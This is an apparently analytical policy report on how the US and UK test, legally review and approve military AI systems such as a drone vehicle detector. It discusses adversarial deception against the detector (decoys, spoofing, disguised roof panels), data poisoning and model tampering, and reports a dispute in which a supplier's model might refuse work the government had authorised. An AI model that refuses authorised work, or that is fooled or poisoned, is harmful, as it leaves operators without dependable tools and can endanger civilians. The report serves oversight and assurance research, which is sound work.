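The semi-autonomous exemption depends heavily on what the analyst does in practice. An analyst who studies each vehicle and one who accepts every box within seconds both select the target, so neither analyst's drone needs senior review. Exempt weapons must still go through realistic testing, whichever purchasing route the department uses.

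Before development, reviewers must verify that there are plans to test the weapon under realistic conditions, "including possible adversary actions". Before fielding, they must verify that the tests assessed its performance under those conditions and that operators can exercise appropriate judgement over the use of force. They also check that engineers can reprogram the weapon quickly, that someone will monitor changes in its surroundings and data, and that lawyers have completed their review.

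The Department of Defense defines failure broadly enough to include jamming, spoofing and decoys. It wants confidence that weapons will work against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures", which comes close to treating an opponent as a normal operating condition. But it sets no attack budget or pass level. It asks the under secretary for research to oversee work towards minimum thresholds of risk and reliability, and leaves reviewers to decide what is sufficient for a particular weapon.

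The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior panel's review in cases of "urgent military need", which Human Rights Watch (2023) called a significant loophole. The separate duty to test still applies, so the damage depends on who checks the tests without the panel.

Outsiders cannot judge how strict the panel is. In 2019, a Pentagon spokesperson said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo the review (Breaking Defense, 2023). Four years later, the department refused to discuss the review of any particular weapon (DefenseScoop, *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews*, 2023).

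The directive may soon change. On 5 June 2026 President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which gave the department 90 days, until 3 September, to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that. The department does not appear to have published a new edition by early December, so the January 2023 text is probably still in force.

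### Legal review under Article 36

Lawyers have to answer a narrower question than the panel does. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I, a 1977 addition to the Geneva Conventions, requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon, means or method of warfare to determine whether international law would prohibit its use in some or all circumstances. The UK is a party to the protocol. The United States is not, but US policy also requires legal reviews of weapons, and Directive 3000.09 calls for a preliminary review before development and a complete one before fielding.

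Article 36 prescribes no tests and does not oblige states to publish their conclusions. The evidence lawyers need depends on the rules they apply. For example, the protocol prohibits attacks with a weapon that its users cannot direct at a specific military objective. To apply this rule to a conventional shell, lawyers can examine how far shots land from the aiming point. If a weapon chooses its own targets, they also need to know how often it chooses wrongly among the objects it will meet.

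Suppose the army arms the drone and lets it attack whatever the detector boxes. In the week over farmland, the network drew 100 boxes around civilian vehicles and 18 around military ones, so a drone that fired at every box would hit more than five civilian vehicles for each military one. A lawyer who saw only the laboratory result, in which the same network wrongly boxed 5% of civilian vehicles, could mistakenly judge the error rate acceptable. The reviewer therefore needs error rates from realistic traffic, with separate figures for protected objects such as ambulances.

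Lawyers usually judge a weapon by its normal or expected use. In war, expected use ought to include use against an enemy's likely deceptions, because an enemy who can make a school bus resemble a launcher could provoke a strike that looks unlawful and film it. If testers have not tried such deceptions on the weapon, the lawyers reviewing it should record the gap or restrict the weapon to places without civilians.

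The detector is harder to classify. It is not obviously a weapon when used for reconnaissance, but a state could reasonably treat it as part of a method of warfare once its detections start to influence strikes. That change of use should prompt a legal review even if nobody has altered the software.

### The dispute over independence and speed

In May 2025 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the office of the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation to shrink to 46 people, about half its previous size. His memo described some of the office's functions as redundant and not required by law, and the department expected to save more than $300 million a year. Senator Jack Reed, the senior Democrat on the Armed Services Committee, called the cut reckless and warned that the office might no longer be able to oversee testing properly.

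The cut reduced the number of outsiders who can challenge how a service plans a trial and interprets the results, although it did not end field trials, because the armed services have their own test agencies. Under Directive 3000.09, the Director is also responsible for ordering some of the further tests of a weapon after its initial operational trials, and a smaller office has fewer people to notice when a weapon needs those tests.

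A Senate bill could further weaken the independence of testing. It would create a command for robotic and autonomous systems with its own budget and operational test authority, according to The National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt*. The command would have a strong interest in the success of the systems it tested. Congress created the Director's post in 1983 largely because it did not trust the services to judge their own weapons.

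Officials argue for speed on the grounds that delay also kills people. The Department of War's January 2026 AI strategy argues that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of imperfect alignment, meaning AI that does not behave quite as intended. It sets up a board that can waive requirements not set by statute. When Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command in September, he said that "the pace of war is changing faster than the process to support it", as The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates ‘Autowarcom’ to expand AI and drone capabilities* reported. The White House blames earlier administrations for "undue bureaucracy", but its memorandum also requires rigorous testing and orders standard TEVV methods within 120 days.

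A Department of War memorandum on counter-drone systems turns the argument into procedure. According to *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's reprint of the department's announcement, approving officials must treat delay as an operational risk and reuse relevant test data from earlier approvals. Officials must give written reasons for a refusal, and if they take longer than 30 days, the applicant must notify the secretary's office. Lawyers generally get ten days once they have the information they need. Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, reported a revision in November to what is probably the same memorandum, so some details may have changed.

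Much of this is good administration. If two bases want the same jammer for the same purpose, repeating the safety review adds little. But officials who must justify only their refusals have a reason to approve weak cases. Requiring written reasons for approvals as well as refusals would be fairer and take little more time.

Senator Ruben Gallego objected to the presidential order within a week. Gallego (2026) asked Hegseth how the department would reduce the risks of any revision to Directive 3000.09 that sped up fielding, compressed testing or curtailed human judgement. A summary from the Office of Senator Gallego lists questions about friendly fire and about opponents who might cause an incident so that the United States loses its bases and overflight rights. Such an opponent would only need to make an American weapon hit the wrong target in an allied country. Tests that measure only mission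 success could miss this kind of attack.

Both sides could be right about different systems. Suppose a detector that works would prevent two ambushes a month, while one with a hidden flaw would cause 20 ambushes before anyone noticed. Suppose also that three more months of testing would certainly find the flaw.

| Chance of the flaw | Average cost of waiting | Average saving from the tests | Better choice |
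|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 5.4 ambushes | 2 ambushes | Field it now |
| 50% | 3 ambushes | 10 ambushes | Wait |

Waiting for more tests becomes the better choice when the chance of a flaw exceeds about 23%. An adaptive opponent raises that chance, but real tests may also miss the flaw, which weakens the case for waiting. Three months of extra flights without an opponent could be the worst choice, because the army would accept the delay and learn little about the flaw that mattered.

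### When an approval ends

Approvals can end on a fixed date or after a change. A fixed date requires a review even if nobody has noticed a problem, but the enemy may adapt the day after the review. A rule based on changes can prompt a review sooner, but only if someone detects the change and recognises that it ends the approval. The counter-drone memorandum permits time-bound approvals, while JSP 936 and Directive 3000.09 rely mainly on rules based on changes.

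This example follows the detector through three events: engineers retrain the network, the brigade moves from farmland to a desert, and soldiers capture a tank with a roof panel designed to fool the detector. The row for Directive 3000.09 is based on an armed version that chooses its own targets, and the row for EASA is based on the version that watches runways.

| Framework | Retrained network | Move to a desert | Captured roof panel |
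|---|---|---|---|
| JSP 936 | New tests, and a new risk assessment if the overall risk changes | New evidence, because the desert is outside the ODD; a RAISO must accept the risk if another organisation takes over the system | The risk owner must hear of it; a new assessment follows if a material change alters the risk |
| NATO principles | Testing continues, and each state decides whether to approve again | The same, if the stated use changes | Each state decides |
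| US Manual 5000.101 | More tests if the change meets criteria that managers set in advance | The same | The same |
| Directive 3000.09 | New senior review if the algorithms differ substantially | New senior review for a modified version; otherwise commanders must stay within the approval | Monitoring may lead to more tests; a new review is uncertain |
| EASA | Controlled release of each update, under the 2025 proposal | Probably a new approval, because the ODD changes | Unclear |
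| Approval limited to tested threats | Approval lapses or narrows | Approval does not cover the new setting | Use narrows until a red team has tested the panel |

Of these events, retraining is the most likely to force new tests, and the captured panel is the least likely to force a new decision about authorising use. If the retraining was minor and the panel hides every tank, the panel is the stronger reason to reconsider authorisation.

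Directive 3000.09 comes closer than the other official texts to tying approval to a known set of threats. It requires a new senior review when a modified weapon's "expected adversarial countermeasures" differ substantially from those considered in the earlier review. But the rule applies to variants and modified versions, so if the enemy introduces a new countermeasure and the army leaves the weapon unchanged, the wording does not clearly require a new review. Retraining the weapon to defeat the countermeasure might require one. The army could therefore face more paperwork for fixing the weakness than for leaving it in place. The next edition could remove this incentive by making a new countermeasure a reason for review.

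"Substantially" also needs a measure. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* reads the directive as requiring new tests when machine learning changes a weapon's operating state. But retraining can change which vehicles the network misses without changing the code. Reviewers could agree a limit in advance, such as a rise of two percentage points in the miss rate for any type of vehicle, and require a new decision whenever the retrained network exceeds it.

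### Where a supplier's terms limit the state

A government can authorise a use that its supplier forbids. The supplier may have written the limit into the contract or trained the model to refuse certain tasks. A supplier that runs the model on its own computers may also be able to change or withdraw the service. An official might, for example, approve reports on air strikes for the evening summary and then find that the model refuses to write them.

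The sharpest dispute of this kind involves Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. In January 2026, the Pentagon ordered vendors to accept "any lawful use" of their models. According to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*, Anthropic rejected contract changes that would have removed safeguards against use in fully autonomous weapons and domestic mass surveillance. The government designated the company a supply chain risk, and the Pentagon began removing Claude from its systems.

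On 25 September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the designation by two votes to one. *Federal court says Pentagon can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* (Huamani, 2026) reports the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude to block work it considered authorised under the contract. The judges did not doubt the company's good intentions, but held that its conduct mattered rather than its motive. The third judge dissented because she did not think the law covered a supplier that is open about the limits it enforces, according to a news report reposted by Formosa Deportiva.

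The ruling lets the department bar contractors from using Anthropic's products in their work for it, but does not stop the rest of the government from using them. In a separate case under a different rule, a federal judge in California had found that the Pentagon acted illegally by punishing the company for its criticism. The Vanguard USA's *Pentagon issues AI contract templates for unbiased LLM rules* reported that Anthropic has asked the full Washington court to rehear its challenge. The outcome is not yet known.

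In the presidential memorandum, the White House calls for contracts ensuring that no supplier can disable a military AI system, prevent its use or materially modify it without the government's knowledge and approval. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026), in *National Security Memorandum Aims to Accelerate Deployment of AI and Streamline Procurement*, reads the memorandum as ordering an end to contracts with AI companies that want to limit government use. The text is somewhat narrower, covering only companies that have "repeatedly demonstrated a pattern of conduct" contrary to the policy, and it allows exceptions of up to a year.

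The demand for control over modifications makes sense for assurance whatever one thinks of the dispute, because an unannounced update can invalidate every earlier test. Armies should also test for refusals as they would for any other failure, since a model that stops halfway through an urgent task may be worse than having no model.

However, removing a restriction does not show that the model can do the newly permitted task safely. A supplier may forbid a use on principle, or because it knows that the model performs badly there. In the second case, the restriction works like the edge of an ODD. The authorising official should ask for the supplier's reasons and test results before overriding a restriction, and the contract could oblige the supplier to provide them.

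### What would show whether speed costs safety

The most useful evidence would be incident rates for each approval route. The department would record how it approved each system, how many missions the system flew, and every serious error or near miss, using the same definitions throughout. It would also have to count losses among units still waiting for a system, or the slower route would look safer than it was.

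Comparing the routes on a small number of incidents could easily mislead. Suppose systems from the fast route have six incidents in 10,000 missions and those from the slow route have three in as many missions. If the routes were equally safe, the fast route would still by chance have at least six of the nine incidents about one time in four. With ten times as many missions and 60 incidents against 30, it would have at least 60 of the 90 about one time in a thousand.

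The two routes also handle different systems. Urgent purchases may go to the most dangerous places, which would make fast approval look worse, while officials may reserve the slow route for weapons that can do the most harm. In a fairer test, evaluators would choose one system that had passed its basic safety checks and randomly assign brigades to receive it either at once or after further trials. Comparing the two groups' losses over the same months would show how the wait affected them. Testers could also check whether the later trials found any fault that the first brigades had already met in the field.

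The Pentagon may not be collecting basic records on its AI systems. GAO surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects, and three did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their systems after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). If a project isn't monitored, a lack of reported incidents doesn't show that none occurred.

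## Are the frameworks applied as written?

GAO's survey of Pentagon AI projects suggests that a framework can fail in practice even when its text is sound. Coverage means the rules call for what a project needs, compliance means teams do it, and effect means systems turn out safer. For the drone-video detector, the rules cover painted roofs if they require testing the detector on them, the team complies if it runs the test, and the test has an effect if fewer patrols drive into ambushes.

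Good results on coverage, compliance or safety do not guarantee good results on the other two. A team can follow a weak rule perfectly, or run an excellent test and ignore the result. Most published evidence is about coverage, and a smaller amount, mainly interviews, audits and self-reports, is about compliance. No published study appears to have measured how any military AI framework affects safety.

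### What the documents leave teams to work out

In *AI Assurance in UK Defence: Challenges in Operationalising JSP 936* (June 2026), Callum Cockburn and Sam Farrow used a structured interpretive review, reading through the requirements in Part 1 of the UK directive to identify where a team would struggle to put them into practice. They grouped the difficulties into eight areas, including the adequacy of evidence and argument, the management of evidence, human interaction with AI, and ethics. According to an automated summary, PulseAugur's *UK Defence faces AI assurance hurdles with JSP 936 directive* (2026), they concluded that JSP 936 provides a foundation for governance but needs better supporting methods, guidance and organisational skills.

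This kind of review can identify requirements that are hard to apply, but it cannot measure how many teams fail to apply them. An experienced detector team may already have a good way to decide when its evidence is adequate, and another team may ignore a requirement that is clear. Two reviewers might also read the same clause differently. The eight areas are therefore best treated as a list of places for an auditor to check.

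In *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?*, Lugo and Davis (2026) examined the Software Acquisition Pathway, the Pentagon's main route for buying software. They devised a hypothetical system that combines images, radar and intercepted signals to recommend targets to a human operator, then followed it through the planning documents the pathway requires. As a control, they did the same for a conventional program that plans fuel-efficient flights. They rated guidance "explicit" if it gave a team a direct instruction, "partial" if it was relevant but too vague to apply consistently, and "absent" if there was nothing useful.

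| Subject | Rating for the targeting system | What a team still has to work out |
|---|---|---|
| Data and data rights | Partial | How to record the origin of training data, how accurate labels must be, and what data the supplier must hand over for retraining |
| Testing and assurance | Explicit, but only with supplementary guidance | How to find that guidance and build it into the test strategy |
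| Cyber security and traceability | Partial | How to link each release to the data, model and software that produced it |
| Management in service | Partial | How much performance may drift before someone must retrain the model |
| Human oversight | Partial | At which review, and by what criteria, officials check it |

The same rules were generally sufficient for the flight planner's data, testing and cyber security. This suggests the gaps come from AI rather than from a general lack of detail in the pathway. The traceability gap matters most when there is hostile action. If the targeting system recommends the wrong target, its owners may be unable to tell whether an attacker exploited the code, poisoned the data or tampered with the model. They may also be unable to return to a version they know is good.

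The "explicit" rating for testing is less reassuring than it looks because the core instructions require a test strategy but give little guidance on how to set a pass mark for a system whose behaviour varies with conditions. That detail comes from CDAO guidance, which is advisory and may not have survived the 2026 policy changes. Lugo and Davis warn that an office that overlooks it may test AI as if it were ordinary software. However, their list of principal documents omits the binding Manual 5000.101, and including it might make coverage of testing less dependent on advice.

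A single specialist in defence acquisition assigned all the ratings, so nobody knows whether a second would have agreed. The analysis also stops at the end of planning. It gives good reasons to rewrite particular documents, but no evidence of what real programmes do with them.

### What people inside UK defence report

In its October 2025 report on its Responsible AI Senior Officers, the Ministry of Defence described the adoption of responsible AI as at "a formative stage". Over half of its seventeen organisations had introduced guidance and training on AI ethics, so as many as eight might not have. A minority said they were not yet using AI. The ministry also acknowledged that it was still turning general policy into practical guidance for particular uses.

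The ministry's main positive finding, that governance matches the level of AI activity, comes from its organisations' statements about themselves. The public report summarises those statements without their supporting evidence. It gives no figures for how many projects received each ethical risk rating, how many tailored the rules, or how often an official refused approval. Readers can learn what the ministry finds difficult, but they cannot check how well it complies.

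*Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Karner, Knack and colleagues, 2026) reports similar findings from outside the ministry. The study, by the Alan Turing Institute's security centre with support from Imperial College London, drew on focus groups and on 15 interviews with officials and suppliers between August and October 2025. Participants described "pockets of excellence" in how defence judges the safety, performance and legality of technology in general, but called its AI assurance "nascent" and "not mature". This is consistent with the ministry's account because governance can match activity when both are limited.

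Several participants considered outside assurance firms critical because defence lacks enough skilled people to do all the work itself. But a buyer needs some expertise to choose a good firm, and senior officials and procurement staff may not know what evidence they can ask a supplier to produce. The UK has no certification scheme to help them. Participants also disagreed about what assurance meant. Some used the word for narrow technical tests, and others for the whole process of deciding whether to trust a system.

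Limited access is another obstacle. Outside assessors often cannot see a system's training data or learn how the forces will use the system, and secrecy limits the work to firms with security clearance. Some organisations also lack suitable computers and realistic places to test. An assessor without access to real drone footage might have to test the detector on public pictures of tanks, which would reveal little about how it performs on the farmland where patrols use it.

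Demand for assurance is growing, partly because of JSP 936. Participants found it useful for starting discussions but wanted more detail. However, some buyers assume that any system they purchase has already been assured, and others think assurance causes delays. One official said colleagues valued assurance less than "running toward delivery". Suppliers hesitate to develop services for pilot projects that may never lead to a larger contract.

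By contrast, one participant thought the intelligence agencies generally did assurance well. Karner and colleagues explain that the agencies adopted AI early and built their own teams when few outside firms existed. The agencies use standard questions and model cards, and they carry out separate technical and policy reviews of each card. This is one person's judgement of secret work, but it suggests that organisations can apply detailed procedures if they have the staff.

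Fifteen interviews spread across defence, intelligence and policing cannot show how common any problem is. The study was also meant to help the assurance market grow, and some participants sell assurance. Its finding of a skills shortage is still credible, because the ministry reports the same shortage and has no obvious reason to exaggerate its own weakness.

### Why duties fade after delivery

JSP 936 calls for monitoring throughout a system's life, but a supplier has to do only what its contract requires. CSIS argued in its 2026 brief that the directive's duties have not yet become contract terms. The directive says only that contracts "should consider" support after delivery, including access to data and models. The ministry's standard terms on intellectual property date from an era of patents, designs and technical manuals, and do not deal properly with training data or model weights,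 the numbers a network learns.

Suppose the army buys the detector on such terms and the enemy adopts a new kind of netting six months later. The army has a duty to notice that the detector is missing more vehicles, but may have no right to the original training pictures and no budget for retraining. According to CSIS, contracts too often treat this work as an optional extra. The army then relies on the supplier's goodwill to get it done.

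Faster procurement leaves less time to settle contract terms. Since April 2026, the ministry has had a three-month procurement route for software and AI, whereas contracts worth more than £20 million previously took an average of 6.5 years to award. The ministry has also published no minimum standard of evidence for each ethical risk rating, so suppliers cannot easily estimate the cost of assurance before bidding. CSIS proposes such minimums, a protected budget for monitoring and retraining, and advance agreement on what will trigger retraining and who will decide. It also proposes that a neutral third party hold copies of the data and model in case the supplier fails or refuses access.

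These proposals are sensible, but the brief is a case for reform and gives no count of the contracts that lack the terms. A determined project team can negotiate its own, and some may have. However, the ministry's organisations told it that they urgently needed more consistent terms, which supports the brief's diagnosis.

Biometric Update's *GAO warns federal AI procurement is repeating the same mistakes* reported that officials working on Maven, a Pentagon AI programme, found it hard to determine which data rights they would need to keep future competition open.

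### What Parliament and the auditors examined

British MPs have criticised the ministry sharply, but mostly for moving too slowly. The House of Commons Defence Committee's *Developing AI capacity and expertise in UK defence* (2025) found that the ministry calls AI transformative but "does not behave as though this is the case" (quoted in The Stack's *MPs tell UK military to adopt fail fast mindset*). The MPs wanted the ministry to become more comfortable with taking risks and developing technology quickly.

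That report is weak evidence about JSP 936. Witnesses gave oral evidence in February and March 2024, months before the directive's public edition appeared. The House of Commons Defence Committee also chose not to examine whether the forces use AI safely, reliably and accountably, because a House of Lords committee had already studied those questions for autonomous weapons. The report shows that the ministry's policies do not always change its behaviour, but it does not show whether teams carry out the tests the directive requires.

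In 2026, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reviewed 13 AI purchases at four agencies, including the Department of Defense, and recommended that each agency require officials to collect lessons from them systematically. All four agreed. Without such a requirement, if one team discovered that a supplier's test data had leaked into training, the next team might never hear about it. In interviews at five agencies, again including Defense, GAO also identified early testing, continuous evaluation and access to experts as challenges in buying AI.

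MeriTalk reported that the December 2025 audit of weapons testing found that the armed services' policies, and the strategy documents of the programmes auditors reviewed, generally did not go beyond department-wide guidance in adopting good test practice. The audit covered weapons in general, but if the services treat AI the same way, they are probably not filling the gaps that Lugo and Davis found in the central rules.

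The nearest thing to a compliance figure is GAO's finding that officials at three of ten projects did not know about monitoring. Even if the ten had been a random sample, the share of projects where officials did not know could be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. The finding shows that not everyone knows about monitoring, but not whether the problem is occasional or usual.

### The case for patience

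Defenders of these frameworks can fairly say it is early to judge them. The Ministry of Defence's *JSP 936 Part 1* was an "aiming point" from the start, and the report on the senior officers covered less than a year of work. Since then, the Defence AI Centre has produced its handbook and a standard process for assessing risk. If the ministry had asked only for what its teams could already do, it would have set a much lower standard and given suppliers less warning of future requirements.

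Officials also anticipated some of the difficulties. The Ministry of Defence's *MOD AI Ethics Advisory Panel* (2024), the minutes of a May 2024 meeting, records a warning that risk assessments should not become a "tick-box exercise" and a reminder to budget for training and technical assurance. Participants also discussed urgent purchases, which may leave too little time for rigorous testing. One comment was that sacrificing robustness and reliability for speed would be questionable.

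Patience is reasonable for the framework as a whole, but much less so for a system already in use, because a test method due next year does not help a patrol that relies on the detector today. The ministry asks organisations that fall short to plan how they will comply, so an auditor could fairly judge even a young framework by checking whether those plans exist and have dates, and whether teams meet them. The 2025 report called its findings a baseline, but without figures nobody outside the ministry can measure progress from it.

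### Records that would allow a judgement

Much of the necessary information should already be in project files. The ministry or the Pentagon would need to collect it in a common form and let independent auditors see it.

| Record | What an auditor could learn |
|---|---|
| A register of AI projects, with each risk rating and every requirement that the team tailored | How often projects depart from the rules, and whether riskier ones do so more |
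| The threats tested, with the attackers' time, access and results | Whether teams tested against an opponent, and how hard they tried |
| Approvals, refusals and conditions, with reasons | Whether evidence changes decisions |
| Contract terms and spending on monitoring and retraining | Whether duties continue after delivery |
| Incidents and near misses, with the number of missions | Whether systems become safer |

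Auditors could check a random sample of projects instead of every one. If they checked 60 and all had run the required tests, they could say with 95% confidence that fewer than about 5% of all projects had not.

The United States has some oversight of weapons testing, but it is incomplete. According to Defense News' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), the Director of Operational Test and Evaluation relies on a contractor-managed system for test data, and GAO has asked whether the office needs its own. Congress also ordered a report on how the office's reorganisation had affected testing, but the office missed the deadline and still had not submitted the report in May 2026.

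Incident records can mislead, because the units that follow the rules best may appear to have the worst systems. Suppose a vehicle detector misses 20 vehicles in each of two brigades. One brigade compares every patrol report with the detector's log and discovers 15 of the misses. The other waits for complaints and hears of three. The first brigade's records then show five times as many misses, although the detector missed the same number in both. To learn whether a rule makes systems safer, auditors would have to search for misses in the same way in every unit, including those that have not yet adopted the rule.
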